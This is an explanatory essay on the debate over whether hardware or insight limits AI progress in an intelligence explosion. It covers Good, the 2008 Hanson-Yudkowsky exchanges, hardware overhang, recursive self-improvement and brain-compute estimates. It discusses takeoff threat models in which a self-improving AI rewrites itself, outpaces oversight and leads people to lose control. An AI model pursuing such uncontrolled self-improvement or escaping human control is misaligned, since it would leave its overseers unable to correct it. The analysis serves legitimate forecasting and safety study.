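# Hardware or insight: what limits AI progress in the intelligence explosion debates

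## The dispute and its terms

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design, then uses each improvement to find the next, until it far exceeds human ability. Since 2008, a fairly small group of economists, AI theorists and forecasters has argued about how fast this could happen. Much of the argument is about which input to AI research is scarce. Those who hold the insight-limited view think progress depends mainly on understanding, so one discovery could bring large gains on existing hardware. Those who hold the hardware-limited view think the growth of computing power sets the pace, while ideas accumulate in small steps alongside it.

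Whether hardware or insight limits AI progress affects how much warning the world would get. Computing power is expensive, and outsiders can see the factories and count the chips. They would have much less to observe if the advance came from an idea, which might come from a small group.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the debates about it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity (the passage is reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably"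 be an intelligence explosion.

This loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement. An AI improves the methods by which it thinks, and each gain helps produce the next. Good's argument implies that the AI would keep improving, but not how quickly. Suppose a machine makes itself 10% better at AI research. If each improved version can find another 10%, the gains compound without limit. If the second round yields only 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, the total gain levels off a little above 20%, and there is no explosion. Which case occurs depends on how much further thinking ability comes from using thinking ability to improve minds or machines, which Yudkowsky later called the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

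Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He also guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". So he expected the machine to need both new insight and a large amount of hardware, but he did not say which would limit progress.

### Hardware, compute and algorithms

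Hardware is the processors, the memory and the connections between them. Compute is the amount of calculation that hardware does in training or running an AI system. People usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. An algorithm is the procedure that the hardware carries out. A better algorithm can reach the same result with far fewer operations, and this kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress.

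Modern AI systems mostly learn their abilities. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Running the system means using it, once trained, on a question or a task. A developer pays for training mainly up front, but pays for running with every copy and every task. In 2008 the speakers instead discussed "hand-coded" AI, software whose design people would write out directly, and whole brain emulation, software that copies a particular person's scanned brain closely enough to behave as that person would.

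Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In these debates, the term often refers more loosely to the steady fall in the price of compute. Because the law describes what human engineers have achieved so far, people can disagree about whether it would still hold if AIs did the engineering.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe both the length of that period and its smoothness, and the terms are easy to misread. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread widely. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would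 bring the fastest economic growth in history. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades.

A smooth takeoff can still be fast and dangerous. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares the path in Tom Davidson's compute-based model of takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

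### The speakers and the dates

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked there around 2010, wrote guest posts in the original debate and returned for the later one. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, had worked at OpenAI and was running an alignment research nonprofit by the time he entered the argument at length. Ajeya Cotra was then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where she had written a long report that used estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI to forecast when it would arrive.

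The main exchanges came in this order:

- **June to December 2008.** Hanson and Yudkowsky traded posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. The bulk of them date from November and December.
- **October 2010.** Shulman and the researcher Anders Sandberg gave a conference talk in Munich on what a shortage of software ideas would imply.
- **29 June 2011.** Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm.
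- **2013.** MIRI collected the posts and a transcript of the live debate as a book. Yudkowsky set out his case more formally in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which the book includes.
- **September to November 2021.** Yudkowsky argued with Christiano, Cotra, Shulman and others in a series of chatroom conversations, which MIRI published almost unedited.

Alignment Forum's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* adds one later post by Hanson, from 2014.

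The main disagreement in the 2008 posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) was about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else, rather than about hardware. In November 2008, Hanson listed much that the two men agreed on, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and that its impact would be almost without precedent. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

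The Jane Street motion addressed the same dispute, holding that those who move first in an intelligence explosion will soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured the motion 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. Hanson later noted that contrarians usually win such votes, so the result is no evidence about AI.

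People's views on who would win depend largely on what they think AI research is short of. Writing up the debate a few days later, Hanson said the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If a few such insights exist and each is worth a great deal, the team that finds one can pull away from the rest. If progress consists of thousands of small contributions from everywhere, no team gets far ahead, however fast the field is moving. What people think is scarce has less effect on how fast they expect overall progress to be. Hanson himself expected that machine intelligence could make the world economy grow far faster than it does now.

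### Before and after AI matches human researchers

The debates often conflate two questions about what limits AI progress. The first is whether the field is waiting for better ideas or for bigger computers in the period before AI can do AI research as well as people can. The second is what limits progress after that, when computers can also supply the researchers.

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) distinguishes clearly between hardware and insight as limits on AI progress. It starts from a forecast that it attributes to the roboticist Hans Moravec and others. In this forecast, computers with more processing power than the human brain will be cheap within a few decades, somebody will probably write the software within two decades after that, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The second step is the weak one, because people can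 own a powerful computer without knowing how to make it think.

Sandberg gave reasons to doubt that step in a blog summary of his talk *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but he did not think machine intelligence had improved as radically. He suspected a serial bottleneck, meaning a chain of discoveries in which each must wait for the one before. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot achieve more than a thousand people working for ten. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody had a way to compare a billionfold increase in hardware with a gain in intelligence, and because it predates the large neural networks of the following decade.

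The more durable part of the talk is what follows from each answer. Suppose that a human-level program needs all the computing power the largest project can afford in some year, and that affordable power doubles every two years. If hardware was the obstacle, the program appears that same year and runs as a single copy, and further growth has to wait for more chips. If the idea was the obstacle and took another twenty years to find, then after ten doublings the same budget runs about a thousand copies on the first day, or fewer, much faster ones. On this reasoning, a long wait for an idea builds up a hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that current software cannot use well for thinking. Sandberg concluded that software optimists should expect an early and fairly gradual explosion, while pessimists should expect a late and sharp one. He found it hard to see how anyone could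 coherently argue for a late and smooth explosion.

That conclusion assumes that running the first human-level AI will take nearly all the hardware its makers can afford. For systems that learn, this assumption is weaker than it seemed in 2010, because a project may need its whole budget to train a system and then be able to run a great many copies of it on the same chips. Hardware could therefore limit progress until the first human-level AI is trained and still be plentiful immediately afterwards.

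One can therefore consistently answer "insight" to one question and "hardware" to the other, as Yudkowsky roughly did in 2008. He thought the arrival of a self-improving AI depended on deep insights. Once it could sustain its self-improvement, he expected it to race through the available gains "to near the limits of their current hardware". The AI would then supply its own insights, and its hardware would limit it until, he thought, it invented nanotechnology. Hanson's emulation scenario is closer to the opposite order. Cheap computers and good enough brain scans produce the first machine minds, and after the easy improvements are made, the rest become hard to find.

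The distinction also limits what any piece of evidence can show. Evidence that compute drove most AI progress over the past decade would bear on the period before AI matches human researchers. It would not show whether a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips could get much done, because no one had a million AI researchers in that decade.

### How well the labels fit

"Insight-limited" and "hardware-limited" are rough labels, and the second is a poor description of Hanson's position in 2008. He wrote very little that year about computing power as a limit on AI. He distinguished between architecture, the most important and least modular features of a system, and content, its many small modular parts. He thought that AI systems were "starved for content" and that researchers put too much effort into architecture. He expected the gains to come from an economy full of people making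 and sharing small improvements. Hardware set the pace mainly in his emulation scenario, where AI is made by copying a brain and the copy needs a computer big enough to run it.

Hanson later moved somewhat closer to the hardware label. In his summary of the 2011 debate, he wrote that most AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. He still listed content before hardware when he wrote that he expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources".

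Yudkowsky, too, thought that both hardware and insight mattered, and that more of one could make up for less of the other. In December 2008 he granted that people could create AI without understanding it at all by simulating evolution on a large enough computer, though he thought the computer might have to be the size of the Moon. In another post he wrote that how much hardware you needed "depended on how smart you were". But he denied that anybody could predict the date of AI from a chart of falling chip prices.

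Some proposed limits on AI progress are neither hardware nor insight. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes a list of seven possible limits that Sandberg posted to a mailing list. The list includes software complexity and hardware supply, but also the economic growth rate, the availability of investment, the gathering of empirical information, bandwidth, and signal delays imposed by the speed of light. Gathering information is especially hard to classify as either hardware or insight, because an AI experiment uses compute and time and, if it goes well, produces an insight.

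By 2021 the labels fit better, because one side had put computing power at the centre of its case. According to MIRI's summary of the conversations, Christiano held that people essentially already had the technology for general AI, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and that the remaining work was to scale it up steadily with more compute over the coming decades. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build general AI, and that whoever worked it out would probably take the world by surprise.

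## The case that insight is the scarce input

Hanson, who liked to check theories about AI against measured growth rates, asked whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted the historical curves. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) admitted he had never thought to check. His theory gave only rough predictions, like "things should speed up here", and he doubted anyone could do much better.

His reason was that different forecasting problems need different methods. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before launch because each part behaves predictably. For something like a building project, the record of similar projects is a better guide than a detailed plan. He thought both methods fail when the causes are about to change, and that the best anyone can do then is picture the new causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. He put self-improving AI in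 this group because human brains had produced all the existing trends and a different kind of mind would produce the next ones.

Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his own trend, a series of past jumps in economic growth, would not continue as before. But he wanted to see the causal analysis that was supposed to replace it. Over the next two weeks Yudkowsky supplied one, listing five reasons to expect sudden jumps in ability: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and "magic".

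### Cascades and cycles

The list rests on a distinction between the resources a search uses and the quality of the search. Yudkowsky illustrated it by imagining that the first self-copying molecules had multiplied to a few tons and were then all replaced with a few dozen modern cells. The total mass of life would drop to almost nothing, yet evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years, because the cells contain the results of a long search for good designs. He granted that any search needs some matter and energy, but he thought the amount was a poor guide to how far the search had progressed, and that the same was true of computing power.

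A cascade happens when one development makes others easier. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. Farming also produced the surpluses that let some people spend their lives on one subject. Steady effort can therefore produce sudden progress if several good steps happen to lie close together. Yudkowsky thought something similar had happened in human evolution but not in chimpanzee evolution, though he called this a guess from a sample of one. He also admitted that predicting what will cascade is very hard. Hanson thought it implausible that writing was the main cause of faster growth after farming began. He found specialisation a more promising candidate, though not an obvious one.

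In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 but keeps growing when *k* is above 1, until something stops it. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers. After adding the fifty-seventh, his team pulled out the last control rod in stages, and each time the radiation rose and levelled off. When they pulled the rod out another foot, the radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000.

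In that run *k* was 1.0006. At 0.9994, the physics would have been nearly identical, but each initial split would have led to only about 1,700 in total before the reaction stopped. Yudkowsky suggested asking the same question about an AI: how many further improvements does each improvement lead to, on average? He admitted that the analogy is inexact, since a neutron can do the same thing repeatedly while a programmer has to find a new improvement each time.

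Readers of the original post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, noticed another difference. Fermi could work out from theory which layer mattered. One commenter thought this put Hanson, rather than Yudkowsky, in Fermi's position, because Hanson was applying established theory. Another replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either. The reactor does show that a smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect. Finding out whether AI has such a threshold, and where, would have required measurements that nobody had in 2008.

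### Insight

Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that reduces the effort needed to solve a whole range of problems. His main example is calculus, which gave people one method for a huge number of problems about changing quantities, each of which had needed its own trick before Newton.

He contrasted this with evolution, which can only try small changes to what already exists. In a parable, he imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then the ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these special cases cover almost everything the creatures meet, and general addition would no longer help them survive. A person who understands addition never needs the special cases. The closest biological equivalent to that general understanding may be the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. It made a vast range of later proteins easier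 to evolve, but it arose by accident.

One insight can lead to others, but not in a regular cycle. For example, nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful. This makes the timing of insights hard to predict, and a team that finds one could suddenly pull ahead.

Yudkowsky believed that AI lacked this kind of knowledge. People can observe the facts and methods they know, but not the algorithms their brains use to recognise a face or retrieve a memory, so they underestimate how much those algorithms do. He thought this explained why earlier researchers had achieved so little by typing facts into computers. Without the right algorithms, the result was "only a tape recorder playing back human words", and adding more facts did not help. He wrote that people had not created AI because these algorithms were hard to discover. He did not think hardware was the obstacle, and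 suspected that an ordinary desktop computer could run a mind about as capable as a human one.

Hanson accepted the definition of insight but pointed out that insights vary enormously in scope. He guessed that they roughly follow a power law, with many small insights and a few large ones. Whether this counts against Yudkowsky depends on the exponent. Suppose the share of insights with a scope above *s* falls in proportion to *s*^−α. If α is 1.2, the largest 1% of insights account for about 46% of the total scope. If α is 3, they account for less than 5%. A power law is therefore consistent with a few discoveries mattering most or with small contributions making up nearly everything. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky offered an exponent for research on intelligence.

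Yudkowsky wrote that economists treat scientists as black boxes and do not ask where discoveries come from, and he invited correction. Hanson and a reader pointed him to the literature on endogenous growth, which models innovation as something an economy produces by spending resources on it. Hanson particularly recommended Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper *Recombinant Growth*, in which new ideas come from combining old ones. Yudkowsky withdrew the remark, but his broader worry still applies because economists fitted those models to a world in which humans did all the research.

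### Recursion

Yudkowsky uses "recursion" to mean the self-improvement loop that Good described. Suppose somebody asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI stores its own memories by the old method. If the AI finds a better method, it can install it in itself and tackle the next problem with a better mind. Human progress has no such step. Evolution built the brain, brains developed science, and science produced knowledge that people use to build bridges but not to rewire their brains.

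Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive, when many inventions had given people new things to improve and each had made further growth easier. Yudkowsky replied that it was at least worth having separate words for inventing agriculture and rewriting one's own source code, so that people could argue about how similar they are.

Yudkowsky did not think recursion alone was enough, and his examples were mostly failures. One was the optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. A programmer can write a compiler in the language it compiles and run it on itself. Usually this helps only once, because the new version finds the same improvements as the old one, only sooner. Yudkowsky then considered a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has checked every possible improvement, so that a faster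 version finds more of them. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster and gains are proportional to the work done. The extra 20% of work then adds 20% of the first gain, or 4%, which leads to a further 0.8%, and so on. The total rises from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and levels off at 25%, with *k* equal to 0.2.

Another was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s and which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, including some for inventing or changing other heuristics, and it could also modify the rules it used to make those changes. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Eurisko designed circuits, as well as a fleet that became champion at the war game Traveller, though the program had never played a human before. It eventually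 stopped making progress, even though Lenat helped prune its heuristics.

Yudkowsky argued that Eurisko failed because it lacked insight. In his view, it made its changes blindly or by following simple rules, so each improvement led to too few others. Lenat himself thought Eurisko had too little knowledge, which is why he moved on to Cyc, a project to give a computer a huge stock of everyday knowledge. Hanson found Lenat's explanation quite plausible and objected that Yudkowsky had ignored it. We can't tell from Eurisko's failure which explanation is right, because nobody ran it again with better algorithms or with far more knowledge.

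Hanson had also asked why Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and planned to have a team build tools for building better tools, never took over the world. Yudkowsky answered that a computer might make people 10% better at some tasks, but a mouse does not design better mice, so *k* stays below 1. It would have been different, he said, if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson doubted the 10% figure, even for making better computer tools. Yudkowsky said he was counting only the benefit that people could reinvest in further tools. This distinction matters for judging AI too, because a program can be very useful in an office and contribute little to the next version of itself.

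Yudkowsky combined insight with recursion and expected the biggest jump to come when an AI could do AI theory. Such a system would have to be able to rewrite the standard textbook on AI, not just edit its own code.

He used "magic" to mean methods that nobody has thought of yet. Victorians who imagined the future might have talked about flying machines but hardly about nanotechnology, which humans later came up with. A mind smarter than people, looking for ways to improve itself quickly, would probably find shortcuts that people cannot foresee. This is a good reason not to set a firm upper limit on the speed of takeoff, but a weaker reason to expect a fast one, since there may also be unforeseen obstacles.

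### Flatline or blow up

Yudkowsky's boldest claim was that when a complicated chain of improvements feeds back into itself, it "should either flatline or blow up". He illustrated the feedback with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest receives a total of $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, while an owner who reinvests it gets compound growth. Reinvestment changes an equation of the form *y* = *f*(*t*), where progress depends on time, into d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*), where the speed of progress depends on how much there has already been. He did not think anyone could describe a real AI by solving such an equation, but he argued that a gradual takeoff would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a very narrow keyhole.

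This is wrong if taken literally. In each case in the table below, ability starts at 1 and initially grows by one unit per unit of time. The cases differ only in how further growth depends on ability.

| Growth rule | Ability after 1 unit of time | After 10 units | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| d*y*/d*t* = 2 − *y* | 1.63 | 2.00 | Levels off at 2 |
| d*y*/d*t* = √*y* | 2.25 | 36 | Each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last |
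| d*y*/d*t* = *y* | 2.72 | about 22,000 | Doubles at regular intervals |
| d*y*/d*t* = *y*^1.5 | 4 | – | Becomes infinite after 2 units |

If a quantity *y* grows at a rate proportional to *y* raised to some power, any power above 0 and up to 1 gives growth that never stops and never becomes infinite. Growth can even be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. For example, if successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit. But if the first doubling takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people have neglected growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, and that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

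Ord's argument depends heavily on generation time, the time it takes to complete the feedback loop once. Growth cannot become infinite at a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Fermi's reactor shows why generation time matters even for ordinary growth. At *k* = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so a doubling every two minutes means that each generation lasted about a tenth of a second. With the same *k* and a generation time of one month, doubling would take 96 years. We therefore couldn't tell just from an AI passing *k* = 1 whether to expect an explosion next week or next century. If each improvement requires a three-month training run, even a very clever AI cannot complete the loop in less than three months.

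The claim is more defensible if it is about how progress looks to humans. Yudkowsky wrote that progress should flatline or explode "from our perspective", and that he could not see how its pace would be in any sense human. Under the square-root rule in the table, ability grows 36-fold in ten days if the unit of time is a day, which would look like an explosion, but people would hardly notice any change if the unit were a century. Only a small range of the speeds at which a machine might improve itself would look gradual to humans, and he saw no reason for AI's speed to fall within it.

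But one such reason is that humans do all the work at the start, so progress begins at a human pace. The pace rises as AI systems take over more of the research, and how long it stays within a familiar range depends on how quickly they become useful. Yudkowsky himself expected programmers to develop a young AI until it could make improvements large enough to lead to others. He thought the change after that would be abrupt, which is the point in dispute.

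He also argued from history. Evolution had searched for better brains with roughly constant effort, and brains had improved at a steady or rising pace. Human brains had then stayed much the same while technology grew exponentially or faster. He reasoned that if constant searchers can do so well, a searcher that improves should do far better. The technology example is weaker because the number of people working on technology grew enormously, as he partly acknowledged. He also admitted in a postscript that calling the growth of knowledge exponential had been too simple.

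He considered whether an intelligent designer might take the easy improvements first and then slow down, even though evolution had not. He replied that this does not explain why the easy improvements should run out near human level instead of far above it. That is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to stop at about human ability, but it does not help much against someone who expects AI to go far beyond that but to take decades to do so.

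Yudkowsky said which outcomes would count against his view. One was that programmers with only partial insight, using huge amounts of hardware, would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely but possible. He did not think they could keep pushing it smoothly past the level of a very smart human to mildly superhuman ability without setting off an intelligence explosion. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have since developed in much the way he thought unlikely, at least up to ordinary human ability.

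### What Yudkowsky and Soares say now

*Foom & Doom 1* summarises the older picture associated with Yudkowsky, in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. He has since restated his views with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main argument, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built. In the book's large online supplement, the two men discuss what AI progress depends on.

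On the supplement's page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they still answer "Probably", and they again use the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction. They accept that progress can look incremental. For example, the length of tasks AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, had been rising roughly exponentially for a few years. But they argue that a smooth curve can pass a point where the consequences change abruptly, as they believe happened when human ancestors' brains grew.

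They do not claim to know what would take AI past such a point. It might be a missing piece such as long-term memory, or an entirely new architecture and a decade of research. It might also be a model only three or four times larger, in which case compute would be the missing input. According to a note on the page, the number of adjustable values rose about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, based on an unofficial estimate for GPT-4. That is about five quadruplings. None of them set off a takeoff, but this does not rule out a threshold at a larger size.

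Soares and Yudkowsky also think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but say their main argument does not depend on it. If AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, they expect the same disaster whether that takes weeks or decades. In 2008, the speed of takeoff was much more central to Yudkowsky's argument.

The success of large models counts against the view that AI could not advance until people understood intelligence. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* concedes that the field advanced by "growing" AIs, after attempts to understand intelligence had led to years of dead ends. It still maintains that intelligence has general principles that people could learn, and cites as evidence the existing mathematical theories of evidence and simplicity, and Deep Blue, a hand-coded chess program whose workings people fully understand. The two men now argue that people need this understanding mainly to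 make superintelligence safe, and no longer present it as a requirement for building it.

That leaves algorithms. In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a single 2017 paper started the whole language-model revolution by describing an algorithm that made it practical to train useful AIs on specialised chips. That algorithm was the transformer, the design behind most language models. It fits the 2008 definition of an insight well, since it made a wide range of problems easier to solve. But it did not explain how thinking works, and its value came from making good use of a great deal of hardware. In a footnote elsewhere in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that researchers can draw graphs on which the transformer was not that big an improvement over competing designs, but they stress that AI nonetheless became much more useful in practice. Even their best recent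 example of a decisive idea can therefore look like a modest step on some measures.

They are unsure whether it will take one more such breakthrough or five before AIs can do AI research and build smarter AIs. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* leaves open whether language models will reach superintelligence, and notes that researchers have already overcome one supposed limit by having the models write out and review long chains of reasoning. It adds that the field may find another architecture if language models fall short.

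Their policy proposals treat both hardware and insight as dangerous. Article VIII of the draft treaty on the book's website would restrict research into better training methods, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and faster chips. They worry especially about algorithms that would let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, because controls on specialised chips would then not be enough.

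## The claim that existing computers already suffice

The worry about consumer hardware fits Yudkowsky's belief, which he already held in 2008, that the right program could run a human-level mind on an ordinary desktop computer. He explained this in a comment on one of Hanson's posts, where he criticized Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

Moravec published the estimate in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did similar work, such as detecting edges and motion. He estimated how much computing power it would take to match a retina, scaled this up to the whole brain, and got about 10^13 calculations a second. He then used Moore's law to predict when supercomputers would reach that speed.

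Yudkowsky thought Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. He also thought AI theory was in such a poor state that nobody had evidence on whether the supercomputers of 2008 matched a brain. He suspected that Moravec's figure for the computing power needed was too high, and that a desktop of the time would be enough, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He called this a very rough guess with "no real numbers behind it".

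A 1996 desktop performed about 10^8 operations a second. The guess would be right only if a well-designed mind needed no more than about one in every 100,000 of the operations that Moravec attributed to the brain. Yudkowsky gave two reasons to think the brain is that wasteful.

One argument for this claim is that neurons are slow. They fire at most about a hundred times a second, while the chip in a 2008 desktop ran at two or three gigahertz, tens of millions of steps for each step a neuron takes. The brain compensates by using billions of neurons at once. But if you recognise a face in half a second, your brain has had time for only about fifty steps in a row. Yudkowsky thought this limit must make the brain's algorithms terribly inefficient.

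A lack of serial steps can waste work. Suppose you are looking for a name in an alphabetical list of a million. If you can take twenty steps in a row, you can check the middle name, discard half the list, and repeat, which takes about twenty comparisons. If you can take only one step, you need a million people to check one name each at the same moment, which takes 50,000 times as many comparisons. Nobody knows how much of the brain's activity is extra work of this kind. Some tasks, such as processing an image, involve a lot of data that you can't skip however you order the steps.

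His other reason was that evolution "wasn't all that clever" in designing the brain. Chess gives this some support. Christiano noted in 2018 that a program can beat every human at chess with much less computation than an insect's brain performs. He found it conceivable that an intelligence no greater than a crow's would outdo people at science if someone designed it for science. But chess has a small board and fixed rules, and Christiano thought human brains are better suited to science than to chess, though he couldn't say by how much.

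Yudkowsky later went further, saying that a superintelligence could probably run a human-speed general intelligence on a 286, a chip from 1982 (quoted in Byrnes, 2023, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*). That is hard to believe, since a 286 is too slow to do even a few operations on every pixel of a live video. He expected less of people. He guessed that human ingenuity might get no further than general AI on a 1995 home computer, and he didn't know whether getting close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand.

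The claim is mainly about what is possible, and it implies little about what anyone will do soon. An old desktop might be able to run a mind that would take people centuries to design. In the meantime, they might build a much less efficient one on a giant computer. When that happened would depend on hardware, even if Yudkowsky was right about the desktop.

### How an overhang grows

If existing hardware is already sufficient, the number of human-level minds that can run at once depends on when somebody finds the algorithm. Shulman and Sandberg described this hardware overhang in 2010. If the largest project can afford *H* operations a second and a human-level mind needs *h*, the project can run *H*/*h* copies. If *H* doubles every *T* years, a delay of *d* years multiplies the number of copies by 2^(*d*/*T*).

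Suppose a mind needs 10^15 FLOP per second. In 2008 the fastest supercomputer, Roadrunner, ran at about that speed, so it could have run one copy. Since 2024, companies have built clusters of 100,000 H100s, which are AI chips from Nvidia. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at the lower precision AI uses, so such a cluster could run 100,000 copies. Because software doesn't sleep, each copy would work more than 8,700 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a person, and the cluster would do the work of over 400,000 people. If Yudkowsky was right and a mind needs only 10^10 operations a second, Roadrunner could already have run 100,000 copies in 2008.

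The project could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Salamon (2011) emphasised that if software is what AI lacks, the hardware may be able to run the first AIs much faster than humans think. In the example, the cluster might run 1,000 copies at a hundred times human speed, and each would do a century of thinking in a year. This works only if the program can use more chips to think faster, and not every program can.

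Sandberg feared that most societies would be unprepared for a late, sudden breakthrough and would have little time to make the AIs docile, while the advantage of moving first would tempt developers to compromise on safety. In *Why early singularities are softer*, he considered several ways to prevent this. People could try to solve the software problem sooner, but somebody would probably have done so already if it were easy. They could work on brain emulation instead, but it might stall for lack of neuroscience and build up an overhang of its own. They could also slow Moore's law, but he doubted that anyone would want to.

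The argument assumes that hardware can keep improving for decades without making the algorithm much easier to find. Sandberg's summary gives reasons to doubt this. Although he thought better software had often led to bigger jumps than better hardware, he noted that hardware had brought some amazing improvements in chess, computer vision and the automated search for new algorithms. If cheap computing also helps people find the missing idea, they will tend to find it before the overhang becomes extreme.

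### How much the brain computes

Carlsmith (2020) made the most careful attempt to replace Moravec's figure, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. One of them, the mechanistic method, counts what the brain's parts do. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

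Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at any task. A single H100 runs at about that speed. His estimate is a hundred times higher than Moravec's, but both suggest that the hardware for one human-level mind is no longer rare or especially expensive.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks even Carlsmith's figure is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argued for the lower end of both ranges and got about 10^14. He then suggested dividing by perhaps another 100, because Carlsmith was counting what neurons do and a programmer could implement the brain's algorithm without imitating its neurons. Similarly, a laptop does vastly more work if it simulates every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than if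 it multiplies them directly. Byrnes admitted he had no justification for the particular number 100.

Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough to run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The PC's graphics processor (GPU), an Nvidia RTX 4090, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second. He estimated that the brain's synapses, which number at least 100 trillion, hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's memory. Most forecasters disagreed. On the prediction site Metaculus, 108 people had given a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second for an AI on a par with humans, about 3,600 times what the card can do.

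A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* objected that a GPU's advertised speed is misleading here because the chip reaches it only when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers. Brain activity is sparse, meaning that most synapses are silent at any moment, and a GPU handles scattered operations much less efficiently. The objection is serious if the program has to work the way neurons do, but less so if someone can rewrite the algorithm to suit the chip.

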